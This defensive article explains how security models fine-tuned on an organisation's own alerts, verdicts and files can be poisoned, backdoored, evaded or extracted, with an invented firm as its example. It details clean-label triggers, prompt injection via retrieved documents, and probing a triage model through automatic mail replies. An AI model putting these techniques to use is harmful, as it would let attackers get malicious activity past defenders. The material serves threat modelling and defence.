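# Data poisoning and model extraction when security models are fine-tuned on organisational data

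## Security models, organisational data and the ways they are attacked

Organisations use machine-learning models to judge whether a file, email, network connection or security alert is malicious. A vendor or research group usually trains the model first on data from many sources. The organisation that buys or downloads it may then train it further on organisational data: its own files, traffic, logs and threat reports, and its security analysts' verdicts on past alerts. This further training on a smaller, specialised dataset is called fine-tuning, and it is meant to adapt the model to the organisation's network. It also exposes the model to two kinds of attack. An attacker who can get data into the training set can make the model learn mistakes, which is called data poisoning. In model extraction, an attacker uses the model's answers to build a copy of its behaviour. Those answers may also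 let the attacker recover confidential records from the training data.

### The models and the people who act on them

| Detection model | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifier | A program, document or app, or measurements taken from it | A score, or a label: malicious or harmless | Protection software, which blocks the file; an analyst in doubtful cases |
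| Network intrusion detector | Packets, or summaries of connections (flows) with addresses, ports and volumes | An alert about a suspicious connection | A router or firewall that blocks the address, or an analyst |
| Mail filter | A message with its sender data, links and attachments | A decision to deliver, mark as junk or hold | The mail server, then the recipient, who may rescue or report a message |
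| Alert-triage language model | An alert and related log entries, as text | A verdict, often with a priority, reasons and a suggested next step | An analyst, or software that closes alerts automatically |

Most of these outputs go to a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into two layers. Upstream, detectors and hand-written rules turn raw events into alerts. Downstream, analysts and increasingly models filter those alerts, rank them and join related ones into a single incident. The triage model works downstream, so when it misjudges an attack, it discards an alert that a detector had correctly raised, whereas a detector that misses an attack produces no alert.

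When analysts close an alert, they usually record the reason, such as a real attack, a false alarm or a known oddity of the accounting system. Each record can serve as a training label, and a year of them makes a dataset that hardly anyone outside the organisation has.

### Training, fine-tuning and adapters

Supervised learning, the usual kind of training, starts from labelled samples. The model gives an answer for each sample, a loss function measures how far that answer is from the label, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss. Fine-tuning runs the same procedure starting from an existing model's weights, so it needs far less data than training from scratch. Teams retrain periodically with the latest files, traffic and verdicts because attackers change their tools and the organisation installs new software.

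Adjusting every weight of a large language model takes a lot of memory and produces a second full-sized model that the organisation must store. Training an adapter, a small add-on set of weights, avoids both. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common design, keeps the original weights fixed and trains only two thin matrices beside each chosen weight matrix. If the original matrix W has d rows and d columns, the adapted layer uses W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. A variant called QLoRA also stores the fixed weights at lower precision to save memory.

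This helps security because everything the model learned from local data sits in one small file, which the organisation can remove or replace. The file should have as much protection as the data, because it also contains whatever the model memorised from them.

Security products available in 2026 use organisational data in different ways. fdtn-ai's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning*, which Cisco's Foundation AI group released in January 2026, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its 8 billion weights and run it locally. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) describes how the group continued the general training of Meta's Llama 3.1 on security text. The *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) paper gives the amount of text as about 5.1 billion tokens, or word fragments. Further training taught the model to follow instructions and to reason before it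 answers. Cisco recommends it for alert triage, among other uses, and offers help with fine-tuning. It wants a qualified person to review the output, and warns that the model may have trouble working out how an organisation's systems, users and data are connected, which local fine-tuning is supposed to address.

CrowdStrike, by contrast, does the training itself. It trained its Charlotte AI Detection Triage on millions of real triage decisions and developed it with the analysts of its managed service, who handle alerts for customers (CrowdStrike, 2025). For each new alert from a customer's computers, the product returns a priority, a verdict of true or false positive, and a recommended action. Customers decide which actions may run automatically.

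Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* explains its verdicts and can use analysts' feedback once someone has approved it, though so far only for email and collaboration alerts. Microsoft describes this as tuning the agent's verdict analysis, which does not necessarily mean changing the model's weights. An agent can also store feedback as text and read it alongside the next alert. Microsoft also has a bulk-mail filter in public preview that learns from how ordinary employees treat bulk messages.

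### Why most alerts are false

The running example is an invented engineering firm with 2,000 employees and six security analysts. Its systems record one million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. The firm's detector flags 90% of malicious events (its detection rate) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). Each day, it raises 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones from the 999,900 harmless events.

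In general, with detection rate D, false positive rate F and base rate b (the share of events that are malicious), the share of alerts that are real is

Db / (Db + F(1 − b)).

For the firm, b is 0.0001 and the formula gives 8.3%, so eleven out of twelve alerts are false. A perfect detection rate would raise the share of true alerts only to 9% (100 of 1,100). Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alerts beside the 90 true ones, so nearly half of the alerts would be true.

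Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, under the name "base-rate fallacy". The fallacy is to conclude from a 0.1% false positive rate that 99.9% of alerts are right. That rate is the share of harmless events that trigger alerts, whereas the share of alerts that are false is 92% at the firm. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) restates Axelsson's case and argues that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

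The same arithmetic applies to CrowdStrike's report that its triage model agrees with the company's analysts more than 98% of the time, which CrowdStrike elsewhere calls accuracy. At the invented firm, a program that labelled every alert a "false positive" would be right 92% of the time but miss every attack. CrowdStrike publishes no breakdown by verdict with the 98%, so readers can infer little from it about how many real attacks the model would close.

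Real queues can be worse than the firm's. Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the operations centre of a US supercomputing facility between 2018 and 2022 in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. The centre had nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were what analysts call benign triggers, where the rule matched what it should but the activity had a legitimate business reason. For example, an alert about an outdated Java version is a benign trigger if the organisation has chosen to keep that version for an old system.

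This is one site with an unusually open network, and the data leave out alerts from individual computers, so the percentages will not carry over to every firm, though the reason for the benign triggers probably will. Whether an alert is benign depends on which machines the organisation has, who runs backups at night and which old systems it tolerates. Nobody can tell this from the alert alone, and a vendor's general training data cannot contain it. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites work by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, who tested people on a simulated intrusion detector and found that knowledge of the particular network improved their decisions more than general expertise did. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) note in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* that hired security teams are hampered by their limited view of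 a client's business processes.

At five minutes per alert, CrowdStrike's own estimate of triage time, the firm's 1,090 daily alerts would take 91 hours, and six analysts have only 48 between them. The team can narrow its detection rules, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that this changes the rules permanently, whereas triage only deals with the alerts they produced. Ndichu and colleagues describe cruder habits, such as suppressing whole alert types, and the blind spots that result.

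Training a model on the team's own verdicts looks much better. The analysts already produce the labels, and would produce about 33,000 a month if they could review every alert. If a fine-tuned triage model closed 900 of the day's 1,000 false alerts and wrongly closed two of the 90 true ones, the analysts would have 188 alerts left to review, 88 of them real. A manager would understandably accept that trade. Whether richer local data also make an attack more harmful is a separate question.

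The labels are less reliable than they look, though. A steady stream of false alarms tires analysts and worsens their judgement, and their mistaken verdicts end up in the training set. Yang and colleagues add that failed attacks and benign triggers are label noise for any model that has to learn what a true attack looks like.

### The attacks, on one firm's triage model

Suppose the firm downloads an open-weight security model, fine-tunes an adapter on a year of alerts and verdicts, and repeats the training every month. Alerts that the model classifies as harmless are closed without human review. Analysts review the rest, and their verdicts are added to the next month's training data.

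*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks on machine learning systems by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker must control. Data poisoning and backdoors require some way to write to the training data.

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training samples so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. An intruder in the firm's ticket system could do this crudely by changing verdicts. A subtler attacker could trigger a series of harmless alerts that resemble a planned intrusion. Analysts would correctly close them, and the next model would learn to close alerts from the real intrusion too. This is a clean-label attack, in which every planted sample has the right label, so checking labels doesn't reveal it. Some attackers instead want to make the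 whole model so unreliable that the firm switches it off.

A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. At the firm, the trigger might be an odd string in a field that outsiders can fill in, such as a device name. The model closes any alert containing that string and handles all others normally. The attacker must be able to insert the trigger twice, first into the training samples and later into the attack itself.

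In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious input at the time of use until the trained detector passes it, leaving the training data untouched. The attacker must control that input, and the attack is easier with some access to the model's outputs. The changes can be simple. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 deliberate evasions, most of which relied on cropping, masking or blurring images.

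The remaining attacks require access only to the model's outputs. In model extraction, the attacker sends queries, collects the verdicts and trains a surrogate model to reproduce them. A surrogate of the firm's triage model would let the attacker test an intrusion privately and find out which alerts would be closed automatically, so attackers often use extraction to prepare for evasion.

In training-data extraction, an attacker queries the model to recover records from its training set. Language models can reproduce passages they have memorised, so a model fine-tuned on the firm's alerts could reveal the user names, internal addresses and accounts of past break-ins they contain.

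Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training set. It works because models tend to fit their training samples better than other samples. The attacker must already hold the record, but can still learn something from whether it was used for training. For example, if the record is a trace of the attacker's own earlier intrusion, a positive result indicates that the firm noticed something.

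An attacker can gain either kind of access without an obvious break-in. Anyone whose email or connection attempt ends up in the firm's records has added a little to its training data. Outsiders normally cannot query an internal triage model, but they may be able to infer something about its output from whether their connection is still open hours later. Attackers also differ in what they know in advance. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model, its weights and its training data, and black-box if the attacker can do little more than send inputs and see results. White-box experiments describe a worst case, so a high success rate in one should worry a firm less than the same rate in a black-box test.

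Three further measures describe how well such attacks work.

- The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker planted or changed. If 330 of the firm's 33,000 monthly samples come from the attacker, the rate is 1%.
- The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the model misjudges as intended. If the attacker wants 50 particular alerts closed and the model closes 40, the rate is 80%.
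- Agreement, or fidelity, is the share of inputs on which surrogate and target give the same answer. It needs the same caution as CrowdStrike's 98%, since a surrogate that always answers "harmless" will agree with almost any detector on ordinary traffic.

Evaluations need to report the attack success rate alongside the detection rate and the false positive rate, because a poisoned model can still score well on those two. Vassilev and colleagues observe that poisoning that damages the whole model usually affects the standard performance figures. But a backdoor that affects only inputs with the trigger barely changes those figures, because ordinary test data do not contain the trigger.

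### An adversary among the suppliers of data

A detection model has to learn what malware, phishing mail and intrusions look like from real examples made by attackers, who benefit from misleading it. In most machine learning, the people who supply the data have no such motive. Patients, for example, gain nothing by fooling a system that reads chest X-rays. The organisation cannot refuse the attackers' data, because a detector that has never seen current attacks is of little use against them.

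Security was the first field in which researchers found poisoning attacks, against a generator of worm signatures in 2006 and against spam filters in 2008. Vassilev and colleagues describe how poisoning can happen in malware classification. Attackers can submit files of their choosing to the threat-intelligence platforms where defenders collect samples. Somebody else then labels those files in good faith, using antivirus signatures or other outside methods.

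Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory, and the same paper describes them as difficult to mount in practice because they require some control over training. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. Someone also submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform to make VirusTotal misclassify that family. The attackers in both cases sent data through channels open to anyone, without having to break into Google or VirusTotal, and relied on the models continuing to learn from whatever arrived, as the engineering firm's model does every month.

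## Deciding whether to fine-tune and what an attacker could reach

The engineering firm has to decide whether to fine-tune before it collects any data. The argument against fine-tuning is that training a detector on more of an organisation's own data makes it easier to corrupt, easier to study and more likely to leak secrets. This argument depends on four premises, about who can write to the training set, how much each sample affects the model, what an attacker can learn from the model's answers and what the model memorises. Some of these premises hold better than others, and the argument leaves out ways that local data may protect a detector.

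### How local data could expose a detector

Adding a data source usually lets more people write to the training set, but how many more depends on the source. Logs from the firm's backup server add a couple of administrators, whereas mail that employees report as suspicious adds anyone with an email address. An extra source can also make fakes easier to catch. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends checking incoming data against other sources. For example, an outsider can easily send the firm a suspicious-looking connection, but would have to break into the receiving computer to fake the matching log entries there. A new source is therefore mainly a problem when outsiders can write to it and the firm has no other data to check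 it against.

A small fine-tuning set gives each sample more weight. Training usually minimises the average loss over the n samples in the set,

(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n,

where ℓ₁ is the loss on the first sample and so on, so each sample has a weight of 1/n. Suppose an attacker mounts a clean-label attack with 50 harmless alerts that resemble a planned intrusion. In a vendor's training set of ten million alerts, those 50 would make up 0.0005%. In a month of the firm's alerts (33,000) they make up 0.15%. Once the triage model closes most alerts without review, analysts record only about 188 verdicts a day, or 5,600 a month, and the attacker's share rises to 0.9%. If only 250 other alerts look anything like the planned intrusion, the attacker has supplied a sixth of what the model learns about alerts of that kind.

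Red Hat, a software company, argues in an undated blog post that a few well-placed examples can have a disproportionate influence. The post gives no measurements, and Red Hat sells products meant to help with the problem. The NSA also reasons from proportions, and suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned samples, provided there are few of them. Experiments on language models complicate both positions, because a near-constant number of poisoned samples was enough regardless of the size of the training set. If that also holds for security models, a small training set adds less risk, and a large one gives less protection, than the percentage of poisoned samples suggests.

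A fine-tuned model's answers can reveal local rules and exceptions. Suppose the firm's backup software sends several hundred gigabytes to a storage provider at two o'clock every night, and analysts always close the resulting alert. The model learns to close it too. An intruder who discovers this can steal data at two o'clock in a transfer that looks like the backup. A vendor's general model would probably flag both transfers.

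Vassilev and colleagues describe a related attack called property inference, in which an attacker queries a model to learn general facts about its training data, such as the share of samples with some attribute. Researchers have demonstrated it on several kinds of model, sometimes using only the predicted labels. At the firm, though, the weakness comes from exempting the backup, and a hand-written rule with the same exemption would have the same weakness. The premise counts against adapting a detector to local conditions by any method, including fine-tuning.

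A model can also memorise confidential records. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work by Feldman, who showed that a model sometimes has to memorise training labels to come close to the lowest possible error on new data. If a certain kind of case appears only once in the training set, the model has only that example to learn from when handling similar cases. Organisational data contain many such cases. Red Hat warns that models are more likely to memorise rare strings such as identifiers and access keys.

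Researchers have measured leakage of this kind in language models, so this premise has better support than the one about local exceptions. How much leaks depends on what form the model's output takes. A triage model that explains its verdicts has many more chances to repeat a record than one that returns only "malicious" or "harmless", although some membership inference attacks work from labels alone.

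### How local data could protect it

The opposing argument is that when a model is fine-tuned, an attacker lacks something they would like to have. This is an inference from the taxonomies of attacks rather than a finding.

Anyone can buy a commercial detector and try files on it in private until one passes. Every customer has much the same detector, so a file that passes one will probably pass the others. Vassilev and colleagues mention a universal evasion attack, a single change that works on many inputs, against the security company Cylance's malware detector. The model that the firm fine-tunes for itself exists only inside the firm, so an attacker cannot buy a copy to practise on, and a trick that works there may fail at the next company. This probably helps most against criminals who send the same malware to thousands of organisations, and least against someone who wants this particular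 firm's designs.

The attacker also lacks the private data needed to train a good imitation. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers who study "gray-box" attackers, who know only part of the system, commonly assume that the attacker has data distributed like the training data and knows which features the model uses. An outsider who has never seen the firm's alerts or its analysts' verdicts doesn't meet that condition.

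These protections are weaker than they appear because the firm started from an open-weight model, so an attacker can download everything except the adapter. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, notes that organisations often train open-source architectures on their own data, and that an attacker who knows the architecture can build a more realistic stand-in for the model. MITRE expects attackers to look for details of the architecture in places such as conference papers and company blogs.

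An attacker doesn't always need a close copy of the model. Attacks designed on one model often work on another, a property called transferability. Several papers attribute this to overlap between different models' class boundaries. In some experiments, the attackers trained a group of stand-in models without querying the target at all. Such an attacker still wouldn't know about the nightly backup, so training on local data may protect the local exceptions better than it protects the model's general judgement. But an intruder already inside the network can collect data much like the firm's own.

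Researchers trained a "shadow" model of the email protection sold by Proofpoint, a security company, and used what they learned from it to evade the real system. Keeping the model private was therefore not enough to prevent this attack. But Proofpoint sells one service to many customers, so the result doesn't show how much harder the attack would have been against a model tailored to one of them.

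To settle the question, someone would have to attack the same detector before and after local fine-tuning, with the same number of planted samples and queries, and compare the success rates. None of the work described above does this. On present evidence, fine-tuning seems likely to help against attackers who prepare elsewhere and to hurt against those who can write to the firm's records and observe the results. A firm can find out how many people have that kind of access.

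### Rules, thresholds and retrieval

The firm can also adapt a detector without fine-tuning it. It can write rules, such as "close this alert if it comes from the backup server at two o'clock". It can change the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alert. Or it can leave the language model's weights unchanged and use retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents or past cases for each new alert and adds them to the model's input.

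| Method | Who can change its behaviour | When a change takes effect | What an attacker could learn | How the firm undoes a bad change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Staff who edit the rules, or an intruder with their accounts | At once | The exact exception, if the attacker reads the rule or finds it by trial | Delete the rule |
| Thresholds | Staff who set the number; outsiders indirectly, by causing so many false alerts that staff raise it | At once | Roughly how suspicious an event can look before the detector flags it | Restore the old number |
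| Retrieval | Anyone who can write to the documents or past cases | At the next alert that brings up the document | Passages from the documents, possibly word for word | Remove the document |
| Fine-tuning | Anyone who can write to the training data or labels | After the next training run | Learned exceptions, and records that the model has memorised | Return to an older adapter, or retrain without the bad data |

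Retrieval involves no training, but an attacker can still poison the documents it uses. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a guide by a non-profit organisation for software security, recommends considering retrieval because fine-tuning a language model is expensive and difficult. Adapters have made fine-tuning cheaper and easier. OWASP also points out that the stored documents control what the model does, just as training data does, and therefore need the same protection. In one respect they need more, because a poisoned document can affect the next alert, whereas a poisoned training sample has no effect until the next training run, when the firm has a chance to test the new model.

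Retrieval also gives attackers more places for prompt injection, hiding instructions to the model in text that it is supposed to treat as data. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, so anyone who can edit a retrieved document can try to instruct the model. Fine-tuning doesn't remove this risk, because a fine-tuned triage model still reads device names and message subjects that outsiders wrote.

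Retrieval's clearest advantage over fine-tuning is that mistakes are easier to undo. If someone discovers a false entry about the backup server, the firm can delete it, whereas a fine-tuned model doesn't store what it learned from that entry in a single place. Vassilev and colleagues describe exact "unlearning" as retraining without the unwanted records, either from scratch or from a saved earlier version. Approximate methods, which adjust the weights instead, give weaker guarantees.

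Rules are cruder, but people can read them. The firm could sensibly write the backup exception as a rule with a named owner, keep its list of machines and their owners in documents for retrieval, and fine-tune only for judgements that analysts find hard to put into words. The adapter would then have less to learn, so an attacker could extract less from it.

### Listing the sources and the outputs

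A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system and what they could reach. For a fine-tuned detector, writing one mostly means making two lists.

1. List every source of training data. For each, note who can add or change records, who labels them and how soon a record can reach training.
2. List every channel through which the model's output, or a sign of it, leaves the system. For each, note who can see it and how often.
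3. Go through the likely attackers (a stranger, an intruder with an employee's account, a dishonest contractor, a supplier) and mark the rows that each could reach.
4. Look for attackers with marks in both lists, because they can plant data and then check whether it worked.

Suppose the engineering firm draws on six sources for its triage model. It pays an outside company to review alerts at night, and it sends an automatic reply with the model's verdict to employees who report suspicious mail.

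| Data source | Who can write to it | Who labels it | How soon it reaches training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and related log entries | Anyone who can connect to the firm's systems, plus employees | The firm's analysts | Up to a month |
| Verdicts and notes in the ticket system | Six analysts, the system's administrators, or an intruder with one of their accounts | The same analysts | Up to a month |
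| Mail that employees report | Anyone who can email one of 2,000 employees | An analyst, who may see the model's verdict first | Up to a month |
| Night-time verdicts | The outside company's staff | The same staff | Up to a month |
| A commercial feed of malicious files and addresses | The supplier and whoever submits samples to it | The supplier, often with antivirus tools | Hours to enter the firm's store, then up to a month |
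| A public dataset of labelled attacks | Its publisher, or anyone who can alter the copy that the firm downloads | The publisher | Once, at the first training run |

| Output channel | Who can see it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The analysts' alert queue, with verdicts and reasons | Analysts, administrators and the night-time company | Every alert, about 1,090 a day |
| Automatic replies about reported mail | Any of 2,000 employees, or an intruder in a mailbox | Every report, within minutes |
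| The firm's reaction to an event | Whoever caused the event, by noticing whether access continues | Every attempt, hours later |
| Weekly summaries for managers | Perhaps 30 people, and anyone to whom they forward the summary | Weekly |
| The adapter file and its backups | Engineers and the company that stores the backups | At any time, and all at once |

Vassilev and colleagues name six conditions that determine which attacks are possible. Five are powers an attacker may have: control over the training data, the inputs at the time of use, the model's weights and the source code, and the ability to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker cannot choose the labels of planted samples.

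A stranger with an email account has some control over the firm's training data, but not its labels, and complete control over the messages they send later. That is enough to attempt a clean-label backdoor. An intruder who takes over an analyst's account can also set labels. The people who maintain the training software control its source code, and the supplier of the base model controls its weights. The supplier is a potential attacker even though it provides no organisational data, because researchers have built backdoors into pre-trained models that survived later fine-tuning.

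The automatic reply is the entry the firm would most likely have overlooked. It wasn't designed for querying the model, but an intruder in an employee's mailbox can report a message, read the verdict, change the message and report it again. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An intruder with ten mailboxes who reported five messages a day from each would reach 1,000 in 20 days. The number could be quite different for mail, because each changed message must still work as a phishing attempt. Copying the whole model is a separate task with its own query requirements. The same intruder could also send messages to those mailboxes and report them, and so appears in both lists.

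If the firm used retrieval over past alerts and verdicts instead, nearly all of these rows would still apply. Strangers could still write to the alerts, and employees would still get automatic replies. There would be no adapter file with memorised records in it, but the firm would have to protect a store of readable cases. Whether to learn from its alerts at all may be a bigger decision for this firm than which method to use.

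### Using the official guidance

The official documents are most useful for checking that the two lists are complete and deciding what to do about each row. NSA and its partners published their sheet in May 2025. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but little in it is specific to them. Of its ten practices and the advice around them, the firm should settle these points before training:

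- Record the provenance of every sample in a signed log to which people can add entries but from which they cannot remove any.
- Require whoever changes a sample or label to sign the new version.
- Protect analysts' and employees' feedback as strictly as the original training data, and test the model again whenever new feedback goes in.
- Treat the model's output as being as confidential as the data that went in. By this standard the weekly summary is as sensitive as the alerts behind it.
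- Ask the supplier of the base model what data it used, and for an assurance that it knows of no compromised data among them.

OWASP adds that the firm should keep training data in separate areas that only the people working on them directly can access. For instance, analysts need to add verdicts but have no reason to edit last year's. When a model learns continuously from live data, part of the training set sits in the live system and needs protection there too. OWASP also warns that merging adapters from different parties creates more ways to poison a model, which is relevant if the firm considers combining its adapter with a business partner's.

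These are recommendations, and the documents don't measure how much each reduces an attacker's success. A signature shows only that nobody has altered a record since the firm signed it, so if a stranger deliberately triggers a harmless alert, the firm will collect, sign and store it as usual. Provenance records still help, because they let the firm find the stranger's other alerts and retrain without them.

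NSA's advice on telling poisoning from drift, the normal shift in data over time, needs similar care. It suggests that gradual changes in performance more likely come from drift and abrupt ones from an attack, but if an attacker planted 50 alerts a month for a year, the resulting change would also look like drift.

MITRE's catalogue is better for checking individual rows against known techniques. Its *Poison Training Data* entry covers changes to samples or labels, whether made through a supplier or after a break-in. According to the *Data* entry, attackers can also change labels produced by an outside labelling service, which is the risk in the firm's night-time verdicts. *Publish Poisoned Datasets* includes altered copies of existing public datasets, and *Poison AI Model* includes harmful fine-tuning of a model before someone else adopts it.

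ATLAS also rates each technique's maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realised. In release 2026.07, gathering public models and datasets to prepare an attack is rated realised, while reading a target's technical blogs for details of its AI is rated only feasible. The ratings help a small team decide what to deal with first, but they describe techniques across all kinds of AI system, so the firm can't use them to estimate how likely an attack on its own model is.

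The documents are updated at different rates. In March 2026, NIST's website still listed the March 2025 edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that the latest phase of the project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Many concern language models and AI agents, which matters to a firm whose triage model is a language model. Since the firm retrains monthly, it could check its two tables against each release before the next training run.

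## Taking samples and labels from outside feeds

Two of the engineering firm's six data sources come from outside: the commercial feed of malicious files and addresses, and the public dataset of labelled attacks. Suppose the firm also fine-tunes a malware classifier. Its 2,000 employees produce plenty of ordinary programs and documents but probably very little malware, so most of the malicious samples have to come from strangers. Most of the labels do too, because six analysts cannot examine hundreds of thousands of files.

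### How an upload becomes a training sample

Much of this material passes through multi-engine scanning services. The best known, VirusTotal, runs each uploaded file through more than 70 antivirus engines and keeps the file along with their verdicts. Anyone can upload a file, and subscribers can download other people's files and the reports on them. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that security companies depend on such feeds because a good classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. They add that harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes custom programs and many versions of popular ones.

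Dataset builders turn a report into a label by counting the engines that flagged the file, but they have no agreed threshold. In EMBER, a public dataset of 1.1 million Windows programs, a file counts as malicious only if at least 40 engines flagged it. One of the Android studies below required four, treated apps with no detections as harmless and discarded the rest. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that a threshold of about ten is common. They also trace the labels in several public datasets, including EMBER, back to antivirus verdicts, so a firm that downloads one of these datasets is using antivirus labels second-hand.

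An attacker's upload can therefore end up in a training set with a label attached. The attacker can hide a trigger in a file that the engines label correctly, or alter a file so that they mislabel it.

In all the training experiments described below, the researchers put the planted files into the training set themselves. The results therefore show what happens once the files are there, but not how often they would get there in practice. The large number of near-identical ransomware samples on VirusTotal, mentioned earlier, suggests that attackers do plant files through outside feeds.

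### Backdoors in correctly labelled files

Severi and colleagues were among the first to study backdoors in malware classifiers. In their clean-label attack, the attacker uploads harmless programs containing a trigger, lets the engines label them correctly, and later puts the same trigger into malware.

The classifiers in this study work from features, which are measurements taken from the file, such as its size or the number of sections it has. The attacker has to decide which features to change and to what values. For this, the team used SHAP, a method based on game theory that explains a model's verdicts. For a file with features x₁ to x_M, SHAP approximates the model's score as

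g(x) = φ₀ + φ₁x₁ + φ₂x₂ + … + φ_M x_M,

where φ₁ is the contribution of the first feature, and so on. A positive contribution pushes the verdict towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "harmless". Adding up a feature's contributions over all the files shows how much the model relies on it and in which direction.

The team built two kinds of trigger from these sums. A conspicuous trigger sets influential features to values that are rare or give the model little information, so few genuine files weaken the association the model learns from the planted ones. A blended trigger uses only values that already occur together in real harmless files, so the planted files look ordinary.

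| Dataset | Model | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER (Windows programs) | Boosted decision trees | Conspicuous, any 8 features | 1% | Over 97% |
| EMBER | Boosted decision trees | Conspicuous, from 17 features that real files allow | 1% | 44% |
| EMBER | Boosted decision trees | Blended, from the same 17 | 1% | 17% |
| EMBER | Neural network | Blended, from the same 17 | 1% | 15% |
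| Contagio (10,000 PDF files) | Random forest | Blended, 30 features | 1.5% | 79% |
| Drebin (about 129,000 Android apps) | Linear classifier | Blended, 30 features | 2% | 57% |

The success rates count only malware that the unpoisoned model had caught. The first row is a worst case, in which the attacker could give any feature any value found in the harmless training files. In practice, an attacker can't freely set most of EMBER's 2,351 features in a working program, and the team's tool could reliably change 17. When the researchers ran altered files in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), the harmless files always kept their label, but only 61% to 66% of the malware still worked.

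An attacker can poison a model without having access to it. In the worst-case setting, a trigger designed on a neural network lowered the decision trees' accuracy on malware carrying it by about 82%. An attacker with a fifth of the training data did almost as well as one with all of it. But all these attackers knew which features the victim's model used, and a firm that adopts a published feature set reveals them to attackers.

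The team then tried three filters on the 6,000 files planted in EMBER. An outlier detector called isolation forest found every file with a conspicuous trigger but also discarded between 11,000 and 15,000 genuine harmless files. It found about 200 of the files with a blended trigger. The other two filters each discarded at least 45,000 harmless files and never found more than two-thirds of the planted ones. Concealing the trigger made the attack less effective, since the blended trigger got only about one in six malicious files past the decision trees.

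A backdoor that works for anybody's malware changes the model more than the attacker needs. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested Severi's blended trigger against MNTD, a method that trains a separate classifier on thousands of clean and deliberately backdoored models to tell them apart. MNTD scored 0.919 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team reasoned that malware authors have little interest in protecting other people's malware, so it designed a trigger that works only in combination with characteristics that members of one malware family already share.

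The researchers tested this on 149,534 Android apps, planting about 100 harmless apps, a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Across ten malware families, between 74% and 98% of the protected family's samples passed as harmless when they carried the trigger. Between 9% and 66% of all other malware with the same trigger also passed, depending on which family the attacker was protecting. The model's performance on ordinary apps didn't suffer. MNTD scored 0.960 against an ordinary backdoor on these data but no more than 0.557 against the selective one.

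The attack also worked with triggers made from real app code, with success rates of 79% to 93% for the three families tested. Having older samples of the protected family helped the defender little. The attack still succeeded at least 88% of the time when the training set included two-thirds of that family's samples, correctly labelled and without the trigger. But all the apps dated from 2015 and 2016, and the researchers mixed them at random instead of training on older apps and testing on newer ones. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the backdoor keeps working as software changes, which a real attacker would need.

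Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, narrow the target further, to a single malicious file. They add a trigger, extra content that doesn't affect how a program runs, to harmless programs similar to the target. The attack takes far more planted files. To reduce detection of the target to zero on EMBER, they had to poison 7.5% of the training data for a neural network and 8.7% for boosted decision trees, or roughly 45,000 to 52,000 files. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

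The team estimates that a completely successful attack on real training sets would take "a few million" uploads. It suggests that an attacker could spread these over a large botnet, or slip the trigger into a popular code library so that other people's programs carry it. The team argues that VirusTotal wouldn't notice because it receives millions of files a day, but that seems optimistic when the files all share the same odd addition.

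These poisoning rates differ by a factor of almost 90, partly because Jigsaw Puzzle computes a trigger for a particular model and family, whereas Shapira's attacker uses the same simple addition everywhere. A firm therefore can't pick one percentage from this literature and treat anything below it as safe.

The size of the firm's sample matters less than how the firm chooses the files. If it draws 20,000 files at random from a feed, an attacker who wants to plant 20 of them must supply about 0.1% of the whole feed. If the firm selects only engineering software, the attacker can upload only files of that kind and needs far fewer of them.

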